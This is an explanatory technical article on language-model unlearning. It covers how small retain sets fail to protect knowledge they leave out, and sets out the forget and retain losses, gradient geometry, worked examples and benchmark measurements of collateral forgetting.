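# Incomplete retain data in language model unlearning and the loss of unrelated knowledge

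## What is a retain set, and why does unlearning use one?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data. In large language models, the aim is to remove chosen facts, texts or abilities and leave everything else alone. Engineers usually do this with a short round of extra training on two collections of text, a forget set with examples of what the model should lose and a retain set with examples of what it should keep. The retain set is nearly always a small sample, and the model can also lose knowledge that the sample leaves out.

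Part of the demand for unlearning comes from the law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to the erasure of their personal data, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, traces much of the interest in unlearning to such pressures. Another reason for unlearning is to remove hazardous knowledge. The main safeguard against misuse is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that attackers can get round these refusals with specially built prompts. A model that lacks the dangerous knowledge cannot reveal it under any prompt.

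### The retrained reference

In principle, a developer could delete the offending documents and train the model again from scratch. Every unlearning method is meant to approximate the resulting model, called the retrained reference. Ren and colleagues define unlearning as finding a model whose outputs are as close as possible to those of the retrained reference.

Hardly anyone can retrain a large language model without the deleted data to use as a reference. Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) call this retrained model a theoretical ideal in *CURaTE* because modern models cost too much to retrain. Outside auditors also lack access to proprietary training data, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. A scheme called SISA makes retraining cheaper. The developer trains on separate portions of the data and saves intermediate copies of the model, so a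 later deletion only requires restarting from a copy that wasn't trained on the deleted item. But the developer has to set this up before training starts, so it doesn't help with existing models.

A model retrained without the forget set would lack the knowledge that only that set could have supplied, but would have about as much knowledge as the original model on every other subject. The original model can therefore stand in for the retrained one on those other subjects. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023), one of the earliest studies of the problem, compared answers to ordinary questions with the original model's, on the assumption that forgetting the unwanted samples should leave those answers unchanged. A developer can compare the unlearned model with the original on any text, but not on everything the original has learned. The retain set is the portion of that knowledge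 used for the comparison during training.

### One objective with two losses

Most unlearning methods fit a single formula. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, write it as follows:

minimise −L_f(θ′) + β·L_r(θ′)

Here θ′ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The forget loss L_f measures the model's prediction error on the forget set, and the retain loss L_r measures its error on the retain set. Because of the minus sign, minimising the expression pushes the forget loss up while keeping the retain loss down. β sets the weight of the retain loss, and Ji and colleagues set it to 1 for the existing methods they tested. Many papers put a plus sign before the forget term and include the sign reversal in the term's definition, which suits some of the methods below better.

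Yao and colleagues tested unlearning without a retain term by training OPT-1.3B, a small open model, only to do badly on harmful question-and-answer pairs. After about 200 batches, its loss on those pairs had passed 60, an enormous value, yet the model still gave harmful answers. By about 1,000 batches, blank space and gibberish had replaced the harmful answers and many of the harmless ones. When asked which language Europeans speak, the model printed the heading for an answer over and over.

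### The forget losses

The method in that experiment was gradient ascent, or GA. A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability p to each possible next token. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next. Ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers this loss. Gradient ascent moves them the opposite way on the forget set:

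θ ← θ + η·∇L_f(θ)

where ∇L_f is the direction of steepest increase and η is the step size. As p approaches zero, −log p grows without limit, so the procedure has no natural end point, and someone has to decide when to stop it. When developers combine gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set, the method goes by the name of gradient difference, or GradDiff. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, give its loss as −L(S_F) + L(S_R), with S_F the forget set and S_R the retain set. This is the general formula with β equal to 1.

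*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced NPO as "a simple drop-in fix" for the gradient ascent loss. The idea comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one dispreferred. NPO discards the preferred half and treats every answer in the forget set as dispreferred. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to such an answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) states the loss in a form that is easy to read:

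L_NPO = (2/b) · average of log(1 + r^b)

The temperature b is usually written β in the literature, but it is unrelated to the retain weight above. Differentiating the NPO loss with respect to the log-probability of the answer gives the strength of the push against that answer, 2r^b / (1 + r^b). At the start r is 1, so the strength is also 1, the value it keeps throughout gradient ascent. With b set to 1, the strength drops to 0.2 when the answer has fallen to a ninth of its original probability, and it approaches zero as the answer becomes very unlikely. As b shrinks towards zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

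The NPO loss is also bounded below, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this for its more stable training. Ren and colleagues cite a proof that models drift away exponentially more slowly under NPO than under gradient ascent. Slower drift helps, but it provides no information about what to keep, and practitioners commonly add a retain term to NPO as well.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the inside of the model instead of its output. As a model processes a token t, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations h(t). Li and colleagues pick one layer, draw a random direction u at the outset and keep it for the whole run. On forget text they then minimise

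‖h(t) − c·u‖²

where c sets the length of the target. The training drags the activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless point, far from the origin. Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that later layers have trouble processing such inflated activations, and the model's answers on the subject fall apart. In practice they needed to update only the chosen layer and the two before it.

### The retain losses

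The simplest retain loss is also cross-entropy, but minimized on the retain set as in ordinary training. This loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the token that actually comes next in the text.

A stricter choice is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At each position in the retain text the training compares the original model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with the current model's:

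L_r = average of KL(p_original ‖ p_current)

The loss is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Minimizing it therefore preserves the probabilities the original model assigns to its second and third guesses as well as its first.

Yao and colleagues found that cross-entropy preserved ordinary performance poorly and that KL divergence worked best, but later results do not support a general rule about which is better. Ji and colleagues made a model forget a Harry Potter text and then measured its average accuracy on six standard tests. Accuracy fell from 66.9% to 35.6% with gradient ascent alone, to 58.3% with a cross-entropy retain loss, and to 55.4% with a KL divergence retain loss. Both retain losses prevented well over half of the damage, but not all of it.

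RMU has a retain loss of its own kind, which penalises any movement of the activations on retain text:

‖h(t) − h_original(t)‖²

Li and colleagues add this to the forget loss with a weight α, which plays the part of β.

All of these retain losses are averages over the retain set, so they do not rise when a change to the model damages other knowledge but leaves its behaviour on the retain texts intact.

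Researchers first used gradient ascent for unlearning in language models in 2022. Yao and colleagues combined it with a KL term in 2023, and RMU and NPO appeared within weeks of each other in spring 2024. These objectives are still the standard points of comparison. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests its method against NPO and RMU, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) lists RMU among the main baselines it builds on.

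### What retain sets contain

| Task | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authors (Maini and colleagues) | 2, 10 or 20 authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each | The other authors: 3,960, 3,800 or 3,600 pairs |
| Harmful answers (Yao and colleagues) | Harmful question-answer pairs | TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions |
| Harry Potter (Ji and colleagues) | 400 chunks of the text, 512 tokens each | 400 paragraphs of web text from the C4 corpus |
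| Hazardous knowledge (Li and colleagues) | Biology papers and passages from GitHub | Wikipedia text from the WikiText corpus |

Developers have paid more attention to the form of retain sets than to their coverage. Yao and colleagues picked TruthfulQA because it consists of questions and answers, like their forget set. When the two formats differed, the model learned to decide how to respond from the prompt's format alone. For the same reason, they used BookCorpus, a collection of book text, when the forget set was a novel. Li and colleagues gathered retain texts on biology and computer security, close to the hazardous subjects, but then set them aside. RMU did better with retain text unlike the forget text, because such text did not teach the unwanted knowledge back to the model. Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead drew their retain sets from web text in the same domain as the forget set.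 Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* that researchers generally curate the forget set carefully and allow themselves more freedom with the retain set.

The size of a retain set can also overstate how much of it is used. Maini and colleagues wanted the amount of computation for unlearning to depend on the size of the forget set, so they drew one random retain example for each forget example. Forgetting two authors took five passes over 40 question-answer pairs, so they made only 200 draws from a retain set of 3,960 pairs and never used most of it.

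Retain sets are tiny compared with the usual training corpus, which Maini and colleagues put at trillions of tokens. If each of the 400 paragraphs in the Harry Potter task were as long as the 512-token chunks they accompany, the retain set would hold about 205,000 tokens, or one for every five million in a one-trillion-token corpus. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a paragraph on any subject also exercises grammar and other general skills, though it covers very few particular facts. Bae and colleagues explain that retain sets are so small because the full body of data to be kept is too large to train on.

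### Planted knowledge and pretrained knowledge

How much anyone can know about the missing part depends on where the unwanted knowledge came from, which differs between the main benchmarks.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, uses the invented authors in the table above, whose biographies were written by GPT-4. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all 200 authors, which means training an existing model a little further. They then try to remove what it learned about some of them. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU "the de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. TOFU's summary score for what survives unlearning, model utility, combines results on the retained authors, real authors and general facts about the world. MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-way Evaluation) applies six criteria to the removal of news articles and books, and also begins by fine-tuning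 the model on them.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) measures hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security that models learned in their original training. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) also targets what models already know, in this case about famous people. MMLU is a general multiple-choice exam covering school, university and professional subjects. It was not designed for unlearning, but Li and colleagues and many others since have used it to check how much general knowledge a model keeps afterward.

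When researchers plant the knowledge themselves, they know exactly what they added. In TOFU, they can remove the forget set from the full list of 4,000 question-answer pairs, and the remaining pairs cover all the planted knowledge the model should keep. With little compute, they can also fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on only the retained authors, then test statistically whether the unlearned model differs from it. But they have this certainty only about the planted data. TOFU's retain set contains nothing from the model's original training, although the benchmark tests a little of that knowledge through questions about real authors and world facts. The gap is wider in the Harry Potter task, where everything Ji and colleagues wanted to keep was pretrained knowledge. They had fine-tuned their model on the text beforehand, so they did have a copy from before that fine-tuning to compare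 with.

A developer who wants to remove virology knowledge that could help build a weapon can collect papers on it, but cannot list everything else the model learned in pretraining. Maini and colleagues concede that finding an exact retain set for a real task is as difficult as finding the forget set. They supplied one in TOFU anyway, because the methods of the day did badly even with that advantage. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) makes TOFU somewhat more realistic by keeping 400 of the question-answer pairs to be retained out of unlearning and using them only for testing, on the grounds that no real developer could go through all the data worth keeping.

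## Why does a model forget knowledge that its retain set leaves out?

Retain sets are so small that they leave out most of what a developer wants to keep. In 2024, Ji and colleagues named this problem the "under-representative retain loss" and illustrated it by asking a model when and where three famous people were born. The forget document was about Isaac Newton, the retain set covered Aristotle, and neither covered the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Before unlearning, the model answered all three questions correctly.

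They then trained the model with gradient ascent and a KL retain loss. After one epoch (one pass over the data), the answers were still correct. After five, the model replied that it could not know Newton's birth details, as intended, and still gave Aristotle's correctly, but it also replied that it did not know when or where Hinton was born. After ten, all three answers broke down into the word "Christmas" repeated, though the one about Aristotle first got as far as "384 BCE". Newton was born on Christmas Day, so the word probably came from the answer the model was supposed to forget.

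Missing coverage can explain why, at the fifth epoch, the model remembered the person in the retain set but forgot the one outside it. By the tenth epoch the model had also forgotten Aristotle, which missing coverage cannot explain because he was in the retain set. Ji and colleagues attribute that loss to the forget loss, which has no upper limit. Their method, described in a later section, avoids both problems by subtracting the scores of a helper model. Three hand-picked answers are weak evidence on their own, but they show two causes of collateral forgetting (the unintended loss of knowledge) that most results do not separate.

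### What one training step does to other knowledge

Every fact in a language model shares its parameters with other facts, so a change aimed at one fact can alter the rest. A little calculus gives the size of the effect. Let g_f be the gradient of the forget loss (∇L_f in the previous section), a list with one number per parameter. Let g_r be the same for the retain loss, and g_q for the loss on some other question q. One training step on the objective −L_f + β·L_r changes the parameters by

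Δθ = η·g_f − ηβ·g_r

The dot product ⟨a, b⟩ multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when the lists point in broadly the same direction and zero when they are at right angles. For a small step, the loss on q changes by about ⟨g_q, Δθ⟩, which gives

ΔL_q ≈ η⟨g_q, g_f⟩ − ηβ⟨g_q, g_r⟩

The first term is the harm from forgetting, which is large when q depends on the parameters in much the same way as the forget text does. The second term is the protection from the retain set, which protects q only to the extent that the gradients of q and the retain text overlap. If these gradients are at right angles, raising β does not protect q any further.

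A KL retain loss also has no effect on the first training step. The current and original models are still identical, so the KL divergence between them is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, which leaves only the forget loss to change the weights. The retain loss starts to act once the model's predictions on the retain texts have changed, and it opposes only those changes. A cross-entropy retain loss behaves in much the same way if the model already predicts the retain texts almost perfectly.

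Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, derived the first term for gradient ascent without a retain loss and measured it on TOFU. They unlearned five facts about each of 20 fictional authors. After 60 steps, the model's probability for the correct answers had fallen from 0.995 to 0.31 on those facts and from 0.995 to 0.66 on other authors. In a second run, they added to the unlearning set five facts per author that the model had never learned. The extra facts hardly improved the forgetting, but the probability for other authors fell further, to 0.41. The gradients for the never-learned facts overlapped far more with those for the other authors, as the formula requires. Kim and colleagues present the formula as a guide to the direction and ranking of effects in a single step, so they recalculated it at every step.

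*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* compares unlearning methods using the same kind of dot product, which it calls the G-effect. The researchers tracked it over about 60 steps as Llama-2-7B unlearned ten TOFU authors. With gradient ascent, the harm to knowledge of the retained authors followed the same course as the harm to the forget set and was similar in size. The harm was greatest in the layers near the input, which the paper associates with general knowledge. The G-effect is also an approximation, because it ignores curvature, or how gradients change as the parameters move.

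### A worked example

A model small enough to solve by hand shows why the retain set protects so little beyond itself. Suppose the model has three parameters, w, and that its output for an item x is the dot product ⟨w, x⟩. There are four items, each a list of length 1:

- x_f = (1, 0, 0), the item to forget
- r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the retain set
- q = (0.6, 0, 0.8), an uncovered item that resembles x_f as much as r does
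- s = (0, 1, 0), an uncovered item with nothing in common with x_f

The developer wants to lower the output for x_f by 1. Without a retain set, the smallest change to w that does so is (−1, 0, 0). If the output for r must also stay the same, the smallest change is (−1, 0.75, 0), because a gain of 0.6 through r's second entry must offset the loss of 0.6 through its first.

| Item | Change in output without retain set | Change in output with r held fixed |
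|---|---|---|
| x_f (forget) | −1 | −1 |
| r (retain) | −0.6 | 0 |
| q (uncovered) | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| s (uncovered) | 0 | +0.75 |

The retain set fully preserves the output for r but does not protect q. It also changes the output for s, which was unaffected before, because the correction for r changes an entry that r and s share. A rise in the output for s is no better than a fall, since the aim was to leave it unchanged.

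Including r in the retain set does not protect q, even though the two overlap, with a dot product of 0.36. The change to w is −1.5625·x_f + 0.9375·r, where the first term lowers the output for x_f and the second preserves the output for r. The second term also raises the output for q by about 0.34. But it raises the output for x_f too, so the first term has to be 56% larger than it would be without r, which lowers the output for q by another 0.34. These changes cancel exactly because q and r overlap only along x_f.

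The length of the change to w has also grown from 1 to 1.25. If the overlap between r and x_f were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the length would be 2.3. Separating a retained item from the forgotten one takes a larger change when the two are more alike, and a larger change can cause more side effects on other items.

Adding s to the retain set makes the task impossible, because x_f is a combination of r and s. A linear model that keeps its outputs for both must also keep its output for x_f. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) proves a related result for single training steps in general. It measures a step's difficulty by the dot product of the forget and retain gradients, and derives a threshold above which no step can meet both the forgetting and retention requirements. A stricter forgetting requirement makes it harder to meet both. Large models have far more than three parameters, so exact conflicts should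 be rarer, but a developer can still cause them by trying to retain everything closely related to the forgotten subject.

### Forgetting spreads to neighbours

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, turned this geometry into theorems. They compare the unlearned model with the retrained reference one example at a time, so that a large error in one place cannot hide in a good average. Their simplest case is linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from n examples whose values contain random noise of variance σ². They remove one example, x_f, by T steps of gradient ascent. For any retained example x_q, the expected squared error then exceeds the retrained model's by

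⟨x_q, x_f⟩² · c · σ², where c = [((1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)^T − 1) / ‖x_f‖²]²

plus a remainder that shrinks as n grows. The proof follows the errors from step to step. Each step multiplies the error on x_f by 1 + 2η‖x_f‖², so it grows exponentially. The same step shifts the error on x_q in proportion to its overlap with x_f, and squaring the total shift gives the formula.

Suppose x_f has length 1 and η is 0.05. The error on x_f then grows by 10% a step, and c is 2.5 after ten steps and 33 after twenty. A retained example with an overlap of 0.6 has an excess error of about 0.9σ² after ten steps and 12σ² after twenty. With an overlap of 0.3, these errors are a quarter as large. The factor c depends on η and the number of steps and is the same for every retained example, so differences in excess error between examples come from their overlaps.

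Dolgova and Stich found the same pattern in image classifiers. When they removed the digit 9 from a model trained on handwritten digits, the model lost the most accuracy on the digits it represented most like a 9. They also removed half the couch pictures from a model trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. After gradient ascent, the model recognised 98.6% of all the remaining training pictures but only 66.6% of the remaining couches. The retrained reference recognised 99.9% and 99.7%.

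The theorems cover linear models and the experiments cover images, so we can only infer that language models behave the same way. The one-step formula gives this inference some support, because for small changes a large network responds almost like a linear model, with gradients in place of the items' features. But unlearning takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way. Direct evidence is mixed. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports greater losses close to the forget set in language models, but in Kim and colleagues' experiment, losses were hardly greater for other facts about the same authors than for facts about different authors.

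### Why gradient ascent does so much damage

Overlap determines which knowledge is damaged, but it does not explain why a model ends up repeating one word. The repetition has to do with how strongly gradient ascent pushes against the unwanted text. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the logits determine the probabilities. Gradient ascent pushes down the unwanted token's logit with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The strength therefore rises from 0.01 at p = 0.99 to 0.99 at p = 0.01. The push is weakest while the model can still reproduce the text, and it grows stronger instead of fading as the model loses that ability.

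*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* traces excessive forgetting to a factor of 1/p in the gradient, where p is the probability the model assigns to a token. This factor gives the most weight to tokens that the model has already forgotten. The gradient at the logits still levels off as p approaches zero, because the gradient of p shrinks in proportion to p and cancels the factor. The explosion happens inside the network. In *Stable Forgetting*, Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) prove that if gradient ascent drives the loss towards infinity, the logits must also grow without limit. The last layer can produce such logits only if its weights or inputs grow without limit, and unlimited inputs produce unlimited gradients. A further theorem shows that the instability spreads to earlier layers.

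The proofs cover only gradient ascent without a retain loss, in plain feedforward networks, but adding a retain loss did not prevent the problem in practice. Garg and colleagues ran GradDiff on Phi-1.5, a small language model, for 1,000 steps. The size of the gradients still reached about 100,000, even though they trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the original weights. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw general performance collapse within tens of steps of gradient ascent. According to *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026), ascent on the forget data overpowers descent on the retain data when the interaction between the two datasets exceeds a certain level.

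The repeated word probably results from how gradient ascent redistributes probability. When one token's probability falls, the combined probability of the others must rise, but gradient ascent raises each of their logits in proportion to that token's current probability. Suppose the unwanted token has a probability of 0.1, and two others have 0.6 and 0.3. One step with η = 1, applied directly to the logits, changes these to 0.03, 0.71 and 0.26. The most likely token gains probability, while the second most likely loses some, although nothing in the forget set concerned it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and lists unlearning among the places where it can occur. Many such steps could leave a single token with nearly all the probability, whatever the question. However, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) cautions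 against predicting a whole training run from one step, since ordinary training on other data may change the course. Ji and colleagues did not test whether squeezing produced their run of "Christmas".

Even a complete retain set does not make gradient ascent safe. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) study the case where the retain set contains all the training data except the forget set. They attribute the problem to similarity between the two sets. For example, if a developer must remove ten of 100 identical training examples, retraining on the other 90 gives the same model as before, so unlearning should leave the model unchanged. Gradient difference instead subtracts the average loss on the ten from the average loss on the 90. Because the examples are identical, the two averages cancel, leaving only the usual small penalty on large weights, which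 drives the weights to zero and erases what the model learned from the 90 examples.

In logistic regression on data made up of mutually unrelated groups, the solution that gradient difference moves towards and the retrained solution lie on opposite sides of the original model over a range of forget-set sizes. Every step then takes the model further from the retrained solution, and stopping early only limits the harm.

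Mavrothalassitis and colleagues' argument about randomly chosen forget sets needs even fewer assumptions. A model retrained without the forget set should be about as accurate on it as on fresh test data. For 1,000 random examples, the chance that the two accuracies differ by five percentage points or more is below 1.4%. An unlearned model that fails on such a forget set is therefore unlike the retrained one, and they argue that forcing it to fail must also harm its performance on the test data. The argument is weaker for a unique fact, such as an invented author's birthplace, because the retrained model would fail on it too.

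Further training on the retain set cannot always repair the damage. In a constructed example with 14 data points, removing two points should leave the boundary between the classes where it was. Gradient difference instead moves the boundary to a position that misclassifies two retained points, whereas retraining would misclassify one. The new position is a local minimum, so small steps of ordinary training do not move the boundary away from it. In experiments with CIFAR-10 images, most settings of gradient ascent, with or without a retain term, either left the model nearly unchanged or broke it.

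### Would a bounded forget loss be enough?

If the push is to blame, the obvious remedy is a forget loss whose push stops. The Harry Potter experiment from the previous section offers a test, because Ji and colleagues also ran it with NPO, whose push fades. The table gives average accuracy on the same six tests, where the original model scored 66.9%:

| Forget loss | No retain loss | Cross-entropy retain loss | KL retain loss |
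|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 35.6% | 58.3% | 55.4% |
| NPO | 54.7% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

Switching to NPO without any retain data prevents 19 of the 31 points of damage. Adding a retain loss prevents more, and the best combination scores five points below the original model. NPO still made the model forget enough. With the cross-entropy retain loss, the model's continuations of the book matched the real text about as poorly as they had before it was trained on the book. Gradient ascent left no measurable match, which is more forgetting than the task required.

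The remaining five points are general knowledge and skills that 400 paragraphs of web text failed to protect, even when the push to forget was milder. Ji and colleagues saw the same thing on TOFU, where the loss on data that should have stayed but was not in the retain set kept rising under NPO with a KL retain loss. The G-effect measurements are consistent with this. NPO did far less harm than gradient ascent to the model's knowledge of the authors it was supposed to keep, but that harm still accumulates over the unlearning steps.

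The damage also depends on how the push to forget weakens during training. NPO weakens it for a whole answer, while *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* proposes a variant of gradient ascent that weakens it for each token separately as that token's probability falls. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 20 TOFU authors under a KL retain loss, a score for how well it could reproduce answers about the other authors fell from 0.83 to 0.13 with NPO and to 0.66 with the token-by-token version. The token-by-token version also removed more of the unwanted answers. Weakening the push as NPO does therefore doesn't guarantee low damage, but a better-designed method can prevent much of it.

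*BLADE* (2026) trains the model to be uncertain about the forget text, but only up to a set fraction of the greatest possible uncertainty, and proves that its loss is bounded. Garg and colleagues keep the unbounded loss and instead limit the weights by passing the adapters through a sine function. On TOFU, GradDiff cut Phi-1.5's model utility from 0.52 to 0.28 with ordinary adapters, but utility stayed at 0.52 with the sine function. However, TOFU's retain set covers all the invented authors that the model is not meant to forget. On news articles from the MUSE benchmark, the score for knowledge to be kept fell from 55.2 to 42.1 with the sine function and to 50.9 with ordinary adapters, though the ordinary adapters had left the articles' wording in the model. Stable training evidently does not guarantee that the model keeps the knowledge it should.

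A proof by Dolgova and Stich supports the same conclusion. Instead of gradient ascent, they consider random labels, where each forget example gets a new yes-or-no label by coin toss at every step. This pulls the model towards even odds on those examples, a logit of 0, but not past it. The model also trains on the retained data with the correct labels. They prove that if it uses all the retained data and trains to convergence, it agrees with the retrained model on every retained example. It can still be wrong on other questions, by an amount that depends on how much of the question lies in the directions of the forget set. The proof assumes logistic regression with at least as many dimensions as examples and a vanishingly small penalty on the weights.

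The items from the worked example show how this can happen when r, with a correct logit of 1, is the only retained example. The retrained model has weights (0.6, 0.8, 0), the smallest that fit r, and gives x_f a logit of 0.6 and s a logit of 0.8. The unlearned model must give r a logit of 1 and x_f a logit of 0, so its weights are (0, 1.25, 0). These weights fit r but give s a logit of 1.25 instead of 0.8. The error comes from the target of 0 for x_f. The retrained model was not trained on x_f but still gives it a logit of 0.6, because x_f resembles r. A target of 0.6 would have reproduced the retrained model exactly.

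A developer cannot know that target without retraining, so Dolgova and Stich estimate it. Their method, Local Teacher Distillation, trains a small network on the 1,000 retained pictures most similar to the deleted ones and uses its predictions for the deleted pictures as targets. Accuracy on the remaining couches in the training data rose to 97.4%, close to the retrained model's 99.7%. The method did less well on new couch pictures, scoring 43.0% against the retrained model's 49.6%, and random labels came closer at 50.2%. A small network trained on random or dissimilar pictures recognised almost none of the deleted couches, whereas the retrained model recognised 47%. The method therefore needs retained examples close to the forgotten subject, and it also trains the main model on the full retained data. A developer with an under-representative retain set may lack both the close examples and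 the full data.

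## Does the damage stay close to the forgotten subject?

Language models usually lose the most knowledge near the forgotten subject, but they also lose some unrelated knowledge. Dolgova and Stich's theorems about overlap do not show how quickly the damage in a language model decreases with distance from the forgotten subject.

### Damage at three distances

Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured this on WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, in *PREUNLEARN*. They turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages on similar subjects near one another, and used a clustering program to sort the passages into ten subject groups. From each group they drew ten forget sets of 50 passages. They unlearned each of the 100 forget sets separately, using two models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three algorithms (gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL). UNDIAL trains the model to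 imitate an adjusted version of its own logits.

They compared each unlearned model with the original on the forget set, on other passages from the same group, and on passages from the other nine groups. The comparison used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

As before, p is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, the same as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. Su and colleagues divided the perplexity after unlearning by the perplexity before. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 5 means the typical probability of the correct token has dropped to a fifth of its earlier value.

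The table gives their averages for Llama-3.1-8B after gradient ascent. The last column comes from a separate check in which the model answered multiple-choice questions about the passages without seeing them.

| Text | Perplexity ratio | Drop in accuracy on questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 9.3 points |
| Same domain | 3.80 | 3.6 points |
| Distant domains | 2.42 | 2.9 points |

The average perplexity ratios were in the same order for both models and all three algorithms. Forgetting some subjects caused wider damage than forgetting others, and some subjects were easier to damage.

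Perplexity and question accuracy lead to different conclusions about how much of the damage is local. Perplexity on distant text more than doubled, but accuracy there fell by only 2.9 points from about 59%, so much of the rise in perplexity may reflect something other than lost facts. All the passages are Wikipedia prose, and gradient ascent on any of them could make the model worse at predicting that style in general. However, accuracy fell almost as much in distant domains as in the same domain. The model also still answered 52% of the questions about the forget set correctly, down from 61%, so the run caused this collateral damage while removing little of what it was supposed to remove. Su and colleagues checked question accuracy only for this model and algorithm.

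### With and without a retain set

Gradient ascent had no retain term in these experiments, so its figures measure the harm from the forget update alone. Su and colleagues set aside 50 retain passages for each forget set, but they do not report whether NPO and UNDIAL trained on them. They took their training settings from *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared software framework whose setup usually includes a retain set, so the two algorithms may have used one. Both did far less damage, with perplexity ratios on the forget set itself of 1.05 to 1.65, against 12.85 for gradient ascent on Qwen2.5-7B. A retain set could explain part of that gap, but so could a gentler forget loss.

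Xu and colleagues tested the same forget losses with and without retain terms, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. They used Llama-3-8B and RWKU, the benchmark about famous people. The forget score measures how much the model still reveals about the person it should forget, and the neighbour score measures how well it answers questions about closely related subjects.

| Method | Forget score (lower is better) | Neighbour score | MMLU |
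|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 63.3 |
| NPO | 31.5 | 72.1 | 62.8 |
| NPO with cross-entropy retain loss | 33.9 | 73.4 | 63.2 |
| NPO with KL retain loss | 34.3 | 73.7 | 63.3 |

Without a retain term, NPO lowered the neighbour score by 15.5 points. The two retain losses recovered only 1.3 and 1.6 of those points, so nearly all the harm to neighbours remained. The model also forgot slightly less with these losses, which may explain some of the recovery. MMLU accuracy hardly changed in any of these runs, which is consistent with local damage, but MMLU can miss a good deal of damage, as a later section explains.

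Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the damage more finely, at many distances from the forgotten subject, in *RippleBench*. They extracted 584 topics from the biology questions in WMDP and looked up the 1,000 Wikipedia articles nearest to each topic. A language model then wrote five questions about each article, for a total of 352,961 different questions. For influenza B, the nearest articles cover other influenza viruses. Herd immunity and DNA sequencing rank between 250th and 500th, and articles beyond the 500th are unrelated, such as lists of films.

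Rinberg and colleagues put these questions to eight versions of Llama-3-8B, each unlearned with a different method. All eight lost the most accuracy near the hazardous topics, and all also lost some on distant topics. With most methods, accuracy recovered as distance grew. With GradDiff, it stayed well below the original at every distance, even though GradDiff trains on a retain set. The same happened with TAR, which is designed to stop attackers from retraining the knowledge into the model. Accuracy recovered smoothly with ELM, which trains the model to imitate one ignorant of the subject. When the researchers repeated the test with ELM on three other models and with RMU on one of them, the curves were nearly the same as on Llama. How far the damage spreads thus seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

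Unexpectedly, the models also did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same or immediately neighbouring topics. Rinberg and colleagues suspect that current methods suppress particular wordings instead of the underlying concepts. The content of the questions may also contribute, since WMDP tests specialised knowledge close to weapons work and the new questions draw on general encyclopedia articles.

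### Predicting the damage in advance

To compare runs that forget by different amounts, Su and colleagues divide the damage to a text by the damage to the forget set:

ρ = log(perplexity ratio of the other text) / log(perplexity ratio of the forget set)

The logarithm of perplexity is the average cross-entropy loss, so ρ compares two increases in loss. A value of 0 means loss on the other text did not rise, 1 means it rose as much as on the forget set, and anything above 1 means it rose more. With the Llama averages above, loss rose by log 5.20 = 1.65 on the forget set, by log 3.80 = 1.34 in the same domain and by log 2.42 = 0.88 in distant domains. This gives ρ = 0.81 for the same domain and 0.54 for distant ones, so loss on unrelated subjects rose by more than half as much as loss on the forget set.

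The ratio ρ is only meaningful alongside the amount of forgetting, because it can look bad when perplexity has barely changed. If perplexity rises by 5% on the forget set and by 3% on distant text, ρ is 0.61. Gradient ascent has a better ratio, 0.54, even though it raised the perplexity of distant text by 142%.

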